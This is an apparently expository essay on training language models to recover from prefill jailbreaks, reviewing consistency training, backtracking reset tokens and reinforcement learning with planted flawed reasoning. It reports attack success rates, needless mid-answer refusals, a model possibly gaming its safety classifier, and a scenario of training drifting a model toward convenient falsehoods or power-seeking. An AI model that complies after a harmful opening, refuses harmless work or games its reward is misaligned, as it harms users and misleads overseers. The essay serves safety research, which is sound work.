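For example, suppose after one partial reply the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the tokens of the most likely refusal 0.05. The score is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.05$, or about 2.3. If the probabilities after another partial reply are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is about 0.4. The method picks the partial reply with the highest score and trains the model to follow it with the complete refusal. Because the scores depend on the model's current parameters, the partial reply it picks for a request can change during training.

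With 50 tokens of harmful text later in the reply, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against the Llama-2 model trained only on harmful openings and 3.4% of the time against the one trained on the hardest cases. With 100 tokens, the rates rose to 34.3% and 5.9%.

The new training had no consistent advantage against ordinary prefills. The two methods were about equal on Llama-2. Training on the hardest cases did better on Llama-3.1 with prefills of 75 or 100 tokens, but worse on Gemma-2 at every length.

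The training also helped against other attacks on Llama-2. Suffix attacks on 200 harmful requests from another set, HarmBench, succeeded 34.5% of the time before the training and 2.5% after. Three attacks that automatically rewrite the prompt succeeded at most 7.5% of the time before and at most 1% after.

These results don't show whether searching for the hardest case is worth the extra computation, because the two training methods also differ in where the harmful text appears. A third model, trained on one randomly chosen partial reply for each request, would separate the two effects. Lyu and colleagues gave harmless instructions half the weight in training to preserve the model's abilities, but they report no measurements of ability or needless refusals.

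### Training the model to disregard the opening

Recovery examples need a refusal for the model to imitate. Consistency training instead uses the model's own behaviour as the target. When text is added to a request, the model learns to respond as it would have without that text. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this to prefills in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

They first record the probabilities the model gives to the first token of its reply when nobody has supplied an opening. Then they supply an opening $\hat{y}$ of $k$ tokens and train the model to give those same probabilities at each position in it. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the loss is essentially

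$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:j})\big)$$

If the model would normally begin its reply with "I" 99% of the time, training pushes it to predict "I" 99% of the time after "Sure", after "Sure, here", and so on. This loss trains the switch to a refusal at many points in the opening at once, whereas a recovery example trains it at only one. Gautam and colleagues also included some ordinary refusals, with a small weight, to keep the model from learning to comply with every request.

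They tried three other versions that match internal quantities, such as hidden states or attention, instead of output probabilities. These compare how the model processes the request with and without the opening. But the opening comes after the request, so it can't affect how the model processes the request, and training has no difference to reduce.

Gautam and colleagues measured success by attack-induced compliance:

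$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

On 50 pairs of harmful requests and openings that were not in the training data, matching the output probabilities reduced this from 52% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to zero for Gemma-3-27B. As expected, matching attention or hidden states did little for Llama, leaving the figure at 46% to 50%. Matching hidden states raised Gemma's figure to 80%.

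A score of zero means that the openings made no overall difference, but the model may still be unsafe. For example, a model that complied with 10% of the requests both with and without an opening would score zero. The test was also small, so even if the model never complied in 50 attempts, its true compliance rate could be as high as about 6%.

The method also depends on the model's usual reply being good. If a model complies with a harmful request when asked plainly, consistency training does not train it to refuse after a prefill. Gautam and colleagues cite other work showing that such training can entrench a model's existing bad behaviour.

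Learning to ignore one kind of misleading context can apparently help a model resist another, since some training that included no prefills still made models more resistant to them. In a separate test on Gemma, compliance induced by prefill attacks was 52% before such training. Consistency training against jailbreaks reduced it to 34%, as did training against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken suggestions. Training the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers reduced it to 40%.

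After the prefill training, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.4% to 58.6%. The effect of the calmness training on jailbreak resistance is unclear because the paper labels the same result in two contradictory ways. A score on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but this score is labeled the success rate of attacks in one table and the rate of refusals in another.

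### Matching ranks as well as probabilities

After recovery training, harmful continuations can remain among the model's likely alternatives, even when a refusal is far more probable.

The usual loss does little to change this, because a token that is already likely produces only a small update. Once the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.99, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.01, and training barely changes their scores. The loss also doesn't depend on how that 0.01 is divided between harmful and harmless words.

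*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that training should also match the ranking of tokens in the recovery examples. Its method, PRESTO, does this indirectly by adding a term to the training objective that limits the model's attention to the tokens of a harmful opening. If less information from the opening reaches later tokens, all the continuations that depend on it should become less likely together.

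This fits Kwon's finding that blocking attention to a harmful opening made the model less likely to continue it. But in the largest safety-trained model Kwon tested, blocking attention removed the harmful content without making the model refuse again. PRESTO trains the model, so it could teach it what to write instead.

PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open-weight models on a test designed to detect the remaining harmful alternatives. The score measures how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request. The average improvement may be much smaller. Another useful test would be whether a model trained this way still follows harmless prefills, such as an opening brace for JSON, because that requires attention to the supplied text.

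### Discarding the unsafe text

In all these methods, the harmful opening stays in the reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to abandon it by producing a reset token, which they added to the vocabulary. The model then starts its answer again, and the software returns only the text after the token. The model can still read the abandoned draft while writing the new one, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

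The researchers used base models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. For each unsafe reply to a set of harmful requests, they tried random cut-off points until a classifier judged the text before the cut unsafe. They then trained the models to follow that text with the reset token and a safe reply. As in Qi and colleagues' method, they excluded the unsafe text from the loss.

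The second stage was direct preference optimisation. The preferred reply consisted of an unsafe draft $u$, the reset token and a safe reply. The rejected reply consisted of the same draft followed by its unsafe continuation $c$. If $s$ stands for the reset token and the safe reply, then

$$\log \pi(us \mid x) - \log \pi(uc \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x, u) - \log \pi(c \mid x, u)$$

The probability of the draft cancels out, so training compares only the two continuations. Unlike standard pairs, these pairs include an example of what to do once a harmful answer has begun.

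The preference stage accounted for most of the improvement. In tests on ordinary harmful requests with no prefill, Llama used the reset token on 0.2% of requests after the first stage alone and gave unsafe replies to 4.8%. After both stages, it used the token on 49.9% and gave unsafe replies to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. Gemma gave unsafe replies to 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without them. Zhang and colleagues report that the method gave some protection against four attacks not used in training.

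Resetting had a mixed effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the Llama model scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while the Gemma model scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without. On harmful requests, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced output speed by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe.

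Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, which used preference training to teach models to correct course after an unsafe response. Xu's method leaves the unsafe text in place, which matters less if the model turns back after a few words than if it has already given the dangerous details. Deleting the text solves the problem only on a service that controls what users see, because anyone running an open-weight model can still read it.

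Starting over is wasteful when only one sentence of a long answer is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trained models to go back to any point and replace only what follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model produces one token that names the type of violation and another that indicates how far to go back. The later paper also reports that a model trained on data generated with the earlier method did much worse than a standard instruction-tuned model on the LMSYS benchmark, as judged by another model. The problem may be the training data rather than backtracking itself.

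### Recovery within the reasoning

A model that reasons first can correct itself before the user receives an answer. *SAFER* (2025) trains models to judge in their reasoning whether a request is safe, using preference pairs that favour correct judgments. For difficult requests, which the model may misjudge at first, some preferred responses begin with part of a mistaken line of reasoning, switch to a correct one and end with a safe answer.

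This is a recovery example with the correction in the reasoning instead of the answer. But a model that learns to correct its reasoning won't necessarily stop partway through a harmful answer. A prefill can also make the model skip its reasoning, so it has no chance to use what it learned. To test whether learning to correct its reasoning helps a model recover in its answers, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with corrections in its reasoning and one without, and compare how often each recovers when its answer starts out harmful.

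### Needless refusals

A model that can refuse at any point in a reply has more chances to refuse by mistake. Suppose that, at each token of an answer to a harmless question, it has a 0.01% chance of wrongly breaking off. If the chances are independent, it will break off in about 3% of answers that are 300 tokens long:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{300} \approx 0.03$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a 300-token response has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Recovery training therefore has to make false alarms extremely rare at every position.

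Inserting role markers and showing the model sample conversations can both produce recovery without training, but they have also made some models refuse harmless requests. The ability tests described above wouldn't reliably show whether recovery training does the same, because AlpacaEval mostly contains instructions that don't sound dangerous and MMLU is multiple choice. A model could do well on both and still stop partway through an answer when a chemistry student asks why certain household products shouldn't be mixed.

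The recovery data gives some reason to expect this kind of mistake. In Qi and colleagues' examples, harmful openings always follow harmful requests and lead to refusals, while the harmless instructions are mostly everyday tasks. A model could fit this data by refusing whenever its own reply contains alarming words. Developers could discourage this by adding harmless requests whose answers sound alarming partway through but continue to the end.

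Zhang and colleagues included training examples meant to discourage unnecessary resets. In these, the preferred reply was safe throughout, and the rejected one began safely, reset and then became unsafe. Their models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety, but on harmful requests they often reset after a safe beginning. Llama reset on about half of the harmful requests, though the model trained without resets gave unsafe replies to only about one in twenty. If Llama would have given unsafe replies about as often without resetting, around nine in ten of its resets were unnecessary.

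The examples may have been too easy. The rejected reply ended with unsafe text, so the model could learn to avoid that text without learning that the reset was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative that they didn't try, in which the rejected reply resets and then gives another safe answer. Since both replies would be safe, the unnecessary reset would be the main difference between them.

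## Does learning to change course make a model more like an agent?

Recovery training changes what a model does after a harmful opening. It may do this by giving the model an aim that it pursues from wherever it happens to be, or by adding one more sequence to those the model knows how to continue. The refusal would look the same either way, so we need a meaning of "agent-like" that experiments can check. Four marks seem reasonable:

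1. The model reaches the same end from disturbed starting points. Researchers can test this by changing the opening and checking whether the outcome stays the same.
2. It treats its past outputs as actions and not as evidence of who is speaking. Researchers can fix its earlier words at random and check whether it draws conclusions about the speaker from them.
3. It corrects its course in cases unlike those in its training. Researchers can plant a different kind of mistake.
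4. A lasting aim guides it more than the latest text does. Researchers can keep the latest text the same and change the aim.

All of these come in degrees, and reaching the same end is weak evidence of agency by itself. A thermostat returns a room to 20°C from almost any temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it is an agent.

### What recovery examples teach

Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples helped Llama-2 reach the same end, a refusal, from different response openings, though such training works less well on openings longer than those it used.

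It is harder to say whether the model now treats the opening as an action. In the training examples, a refusal follows a harmful opening where a harmful continuation usually would, and a model could fit this in two ways. It could learn that the opening is no evidence about the speaker. Or it could learn that some speakers begin to help and then refuse, and infer from the opening that it is writing as one of them. If it learned the second, the opening should still affect other things, such as how often the speaker contradicts itself later. We can't tell which it learned from attack success rates, because the model refuses in both cases.

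Recovery also carried over to requests outside the training set and to some other attacks. But these all involved harmful requests, so the model only had to extend a rule about harm to new cases.

The evidence is weakest for a lasting aim. In every training example, the refusal starts right after the harmful opening, and the request and that opening are enough to predict it. A model can learn these examples perfectly without keeping track of anything for longer.

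### Correcting an error or continuing a new pattern

Recovery could be called goal-directed because the model behaves as though it had a target. When something pushes it off its usual answer, it returns to that answer, and it can do so from many different points. Correcting deviations from a target is a large part of what we mean by pursuing a goal. On this view, it doesn't matter that training produced the behaviour, because a machine's goals have to come from somewhere.

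The case against seeing the model as more like an agent is that training on recovery examples uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, which doesn't refer to harm. If developers replaced every refusal in those examples with a soup recipe, the same training would teach the model to follow harmful openings with soup recipes, and nobody would conclude that it now aimed to spread them. On this reading, the model still continues text in the most likely way, and training has made refusal a likely continuation of a harmful opening.

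The soup example shows that recovering in the trained cases is no evidence of an aim, but not that training can't produce one. A reward could favour soup recipes just as easily, yet reinforcement learning has produced chess programs that most people would describe as trying to win. Evidence of an aim has to come from cases where an aim and a pattern would lead to different replies.

### A planted error and an unwanted promise

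Suppose two models have both learned to refuse after harmful openings, and researchers then prefill their replies with two other kinds of opening. In one, a user asks for help planning a trip to Australia's capital, and the reply begins by naming Sydney. In the other, a shop's assistant has been told that only a manager can approve refunds, but its reply begins by promising the customer a full refund. The invented figures below show how often each model retracts the opening.

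| Planted opening | Before recovery training | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Factual error | 40% | 41% | 80% |
| Unwanted promise | 20% | 19% | 70% |

Both models practised on the same harmful openings, but Model A learned something about harmful openings only, while Model B learned something more general. Model A usually goes on to recommend hotels near the Opera House and to tell the customer when the money will arrive.

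The promise is the more informative case. Writers often correct factual slips, so a text predictor has plenty of examples to learn from. A sentence promising a refund is neither false nor alarming in itself, and is a mistake only because of an earlier instruction. To withdraw it, the model has to compare its latest words with what it is supposed to be doing.

Model B might still have learned a broad pattern in which replies contradict their openings. As a control, researchers would therefore have to include openings that need no correction, such as one that names Canberra or promises a refund that the instructions allow. If Model B kept those openings and withdrew the faulty ones, the pattern would be that its replies end up serving the instructions. It would then make little practical difference whether we called this a pattern or an aim.

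Models correct some planted errors even without recovery training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models start solving math problems, used another model to put an error into the first 100 tokens, and let each model finish. They also gave every model the same set of beginnings, written by a different model. The table shows how often five of the models reached the right answer on school-level word problems.

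| Model | No error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 are not reasoning models, but they still recovered about two times in five. Any test of transfer has to subtract this starting rate. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the model being tested would have been unlikely to write them.

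How a model handles its own errors should also show whether it treats its own words as actions. An agent has no reason to trust a false statement more because it made the statement itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open-weight models the same error either in the user's message or at the start of their own reply. Tsui calls the share of accuracy a model loses when the error is its own, rather than the user's, the blind spot. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 21% when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5%.

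Fine-tuning a model to imitate 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, so imitation can teach a model to correct its own errors and not just a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot more, by 89.3%, without any training. But when the error is the user's, the model also starts a new turn, and Tsui notes that the design can't separate whose error it is from where it appears. Some of the blind spot may be the same effect that makes models refuse after a new role marker.

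### Training a model on its own actions

Recovery examples train a model to imitate text from another source. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies what changes when a model trains on its own actions instead. The paper starts with a model that predicts an expert's moves and has it play the moves it predicts. Even a perfect predictor can play badly this way, and the paper describes two reasons.

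One is the error in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. For example, a chat model may guess that a paper's author was called Maxwell, then treat that guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper.

The other reason is predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model picks its next move as though a less capable player would make the later ones. They illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a game that starts with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Of the games that start with a diamond, only a quarter win. So when we ask the model for a first move that goes with winning, it gives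 the diamond a probability of

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \tfrac13$$

Yet this model would always win if it started with a diamond, because in winning games that start with a diamond, the next two cards are diamonds too. It avoids the best first move because the players it learned from usually wouldn't have followed it with two more diamonds.

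Retraining the model on its own winning games removes the problem. Its games that start with a diamond now always win, so if $q$ is its current probability of starting with a diamond, the next version's is

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + \tfrac12(1-q)}$$

This doubles the odds each time, taking the probability from 33% to 50%, 67%, 80% and on towards certainty. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite games, a model that starts by giving every move some probability will converge on an optimal way of playing if it is repeatedly retrained on its own successes.

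The test of the delusion used a padlock with 15 two-way switches that opens when every switch matches a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed at random. In the training games, experts knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that were wrong. A small network could learn the first ten digits from these games, but not the last five. It also learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished with the last five switches. When the network flipped those switches by guessing, it still predicted that the lock would open.

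The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the network's probability that the lock was about to open and the true probability. They then had the network play, labelled its failed games as failures, and trained it further on the results.

| Network | Delusion | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Trained further on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
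| Trained only on games with random moves | Not reported | 0.05% |

If the true chance that the lock will open is one in four, a network that assigns this a probability of 100% has a divergence of $\ln 4$, which is 1.3863. A divergence of 0.1773 would mean that the network assigns it a probability of about 53%. So the delusion became much smaller but didn't disappear.

The network had learned that its own moves were poor evidence about the code, but it opened the lock about as often as before. A model can therefore become more like an agent in how it treats its past outputs without getting noticeably better at reaching its goal.

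In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a network on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then retrained it twice on games it had played while aiming to win. Against an opponent who moved at random, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The researchers point out that their theory guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

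### From padlocks to chat models

The padlock experiment shows that training a network on its own actions can reduce this kind of delusion. But the network had three layers, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to future work. We can't tell from the experiment how much of a chat model's response to prefills is such a delusion.

The padlock task and a prefill also differ in what is hidden. The padlock's code exists before the first move, and the network gets feedback from the lock when it is wrong. With a prefill, the hidden fact is something like the speaker's character or willingness to help, which the text may not have settled. The model gets no such feedback about that fact, and the nearest substitute is a reward for the finished reply.

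The most useful lesson may be that the training data needs openings that don't predict the rest of the reply. Retraining worked because the network's guesses had no connection with the secret code, so the new games contained no such link to learn. Ordinary training on a chat model's own replies does contain a link, because the model mostly writes a compliant opening when it is going to comply. To break the link, someone has to insert openings regardless of what the model would have done. On this argument, reinforcement learning should leave much of the weakness in place unless training includes inserted openings.

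### Does reinforcement learning teach something that imitation doesn't?

An experiment on reasoning models fits that prediction. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started half of the safety-related training replies with up to 500 words of bad reasoning from another model. This reasoning leaned towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model being trained wrote the rest of each reply and was rewarded based only on its final answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the final answers of an 8-billion-parameter model safe on StrongREJECT, with and without planted reasoning.

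| Training | Nothing planted | Bad reasoning planted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 12.8 |
| Imitation | 73.5% | 57.5% | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 17.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with planted reasoning | 99.7% | 98.7% | 1.0 |

With bad reasoning planted, ordinary reinforcement learning did far better than imitation. But it also did far better with nothing planted, and the planted reasoning lowered its performance by at least as much as it did after imitation. Practice with bad reasoning nearly eliminated the drop. It did the same in a 14-billion-parameter model, where the drop was 26.3 points after imitation, 18.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.0 after practice.

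The comparison lacks a model trained to imitate written recoveries from the same bad reasoning. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 98.7% comes from reinforcement learning and how much from practice at recovering. Peng and colleagues tested the reset-token method of Zhang and colleagues, which combines imitation with preference training, and it scored 67.5% when bad reasoning was planted. That method is a loose substitute for the missing model, because it teaches a model to start over instead of reasoning its way back.

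Several of their other results bear on the four marks:

- The trained model reached the same end even when the researchers kept disturbing it. After they had planted the reasoning three times in one exchange, it was still safe 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- It corrected in both directions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, its helpfulness score was 91.9%, against 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A single pattern of "harmful start, then refusal" can't produce that, though a pair of patterns could.
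- It often questioned its reasoning late. The first such moment fell in the first quarter of its own reasoning 31% of the time, and in the following quarters 32%, 25% and 12%. A model that took each new sentence of bad reasoning as further evidence about the speaker should turn back early or hardly ever.

Another result favours the pattern reading. When the researchers planted bad reasoning in all the harmful training requests instead of half, the model became less safe on requests with nothing planted, though it still did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the planted text and hadn't learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. An agent that had acquired the aim of answering safely should find requests with nothing planted easier.

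The paper also reports that models without safety training on planted reasoning tend to follow poor mathematical reasoning. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% on a set of competition problems, but only 82.8% when it started from a weaker model's work. If the safety training also made models better at abandoning bad mathematics, that would be real evidence that they can correct themselves in unfamiliar cases. The paper leaves the extension to mathematics for future work.

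Other studies have mixed results. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work that attributes usable self-correction to reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. But Tsui's 5,306 examples are evidence that imitation can produce much of it. In safety training, *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that imitation helped with one dataset but did little, or even some harm, with two others. It suggests that the first dataset helped because its text came from DeepSeek-R1 and so resembled what the tested models, which derive from R1, would write themselves. If so, the advantage comes from familiar text rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

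The two kinds of training are in fact closer than their names suggest. If a reply $y$ earns a reward $R$ of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the basic gradient of reinforcement learning is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Failed replies contribute nothing, and each successful one contributes exactly what it would in supervised fine-tuning. So the model learns to imitate its own successful replies, and it generates new ones after every update. More advanced methods also make failed replies less likely. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) falls in between, because it builds recovery examples from a model's own failed attempts and then trains on them by imitation. It reports that the models learned to detect errors and correct their reasoning as they went.

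A model may also learn different things from imitation and from reinforcement learning. In mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that models that first imitated only the form of a solution did better after reinforcement learning than models that first imitated correct solutions. This held whether or not the arithmetic in the examples was right. By analogy, written recoveries might teach a model what a change of course looks like, and rewards might teach it when to make one, but nobody has shown this for harmful openings.

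Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that recovery carries over to unfamiliar text either. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, QwQ, which had such training, recovered from 66% of errors in its own text but only 24% of those in another model's. They found that it began to check itself only when the text it was continuing suited its usual style. DeepSeek-R1 recovered roughly equally well from both kinds of error, but it is also about twenty times larger.

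### Whose aim would it be?

If a model did acquire an aim through such training, the aim might belong to the network or to the Assistant it plays. In the comments on *The persona selection model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that heavy reinforcement learning will gradually erase this distinction. In his scenario, the base model can simulate any author. Safety training then builds one author's properties into the network, and these become its identity. Later training on long tasks distorts that identity. The model might keep the word "honest" while its meaning shifts to allow convenient falsehoods. Or a subgoal, such as gathering resources, might become a goal in its own right.

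A co-author of the essay replied that it was hard to tell what this meant. Characters might account for less and less of what the system does, or the network might be playing a worse Assistant. Either could lead to behaviour such as seeking power, and the co-author knew of no good evidence for telling these kinds of agency apart.

Kokotajlo answered that the goals would be the Assistant's, but that the term "Assistant" becomes misleading once training has made the model very different from a text predictor. He did not expect a separate alien agent to form behind the character. The author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which differ greatly from one another and from the limb they evolved from. Kokotajlo agreed with the author's description that the result would still descend from the Assistant but look less and less like any character in the original training text.

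They disagree less than they first seemed to, mainly about how long it will stay useful to distinguish the character from the network. The exchange matters for recovery because none of the four marks depends on which of the two has the aim. A network with an aim and a network that reliably plays a character with one could pass the same tests. If Kokotajlo is right, enough reinforcement learning would remove the question of which one has the aim.

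His point about distorted meanings is also a reason to check whether a model rewarded for safe answers has only learned to satisfy whatever scores them. Peng and colleagues used a safety classifier to supply the reward, so their model could have learned that classifier's quirks. Three people re-scored 250 replies and judged 92.8% safe after practice with planted reasoning, compared with 82.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the improvement was not limited to the classifier's scores.

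### An experiment to separate the readings

Researchers could start with four copies of one safety-trained model and give them the same harmful requests. The first copy would train on recoveries that another model wrote after harmful openings. The second would continue the same openings itself and train only on the continuations that recovered. The third would undergo reinforcement learning on its own continuations. The fourth, a control, would train on ordinary refusals with no harmful openings. Training would stop when each of the first three recovered from 95% of new harmful openings, so that later differences between them couldn't come from one having learned the task better.

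All four would then face planted factual errors, unwanted promises and needless refusals, together with sound openings that they ought to keep. For each kind of mistake, the score would be

$$T = P(\text{withdraws} \mid \text{bad opening}) - P(\text{withdraws} \mid \text{sound opening})$$

A model that contradicts every opening scores zero, and so does one that never changes course. The important comparison is how far $T$ rises above the control's $T$. With 400 openings of each type, each rate would be uncertain by at most about five percentage points either way.

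Two further tests would use the same copies. In the first, the promise of a refund always has the same wording, but the opening instructions allow refunds in half the cases and forbid them in the other half. Several unrelated exchanges separate the instructions from the promise. A model that responds mainly to the latest text should treat both cases alike. In the second test, the sampling program blocks the usual words of refusal after a harmful opening. A model that has learned a particular sequence should often return to the harmful answer, while one with an aim should find another way to avoid it, such as changing the subject or giving safety advice.

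If recovery training only makes the pattern "harmful start, then refusal" more likely, all three trained copies should do well on new harmful openings, score about the same as the control on everything else, and do badly when they can't use their usual words. If it gives the model a more general aim, $T$ should rise for mistakes that weren't in the training, and the refund should depend on the instructions. If the copy that imitated itself does better than the one that imitated another model, that would suggest that training on the model's own text helps, and a further improvement from reinforcement learning would suggest that learning from failure helps too.

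Success wouldn't refute the simulator account, since the aim could still belong to a simulated character. Failure would be more informative, because it would show that the model had learned to abandon one kind of answer and little else. The experiment would also need only modest computing power by current standards. Peng and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 requests with 32 graphics processors, and published their code.
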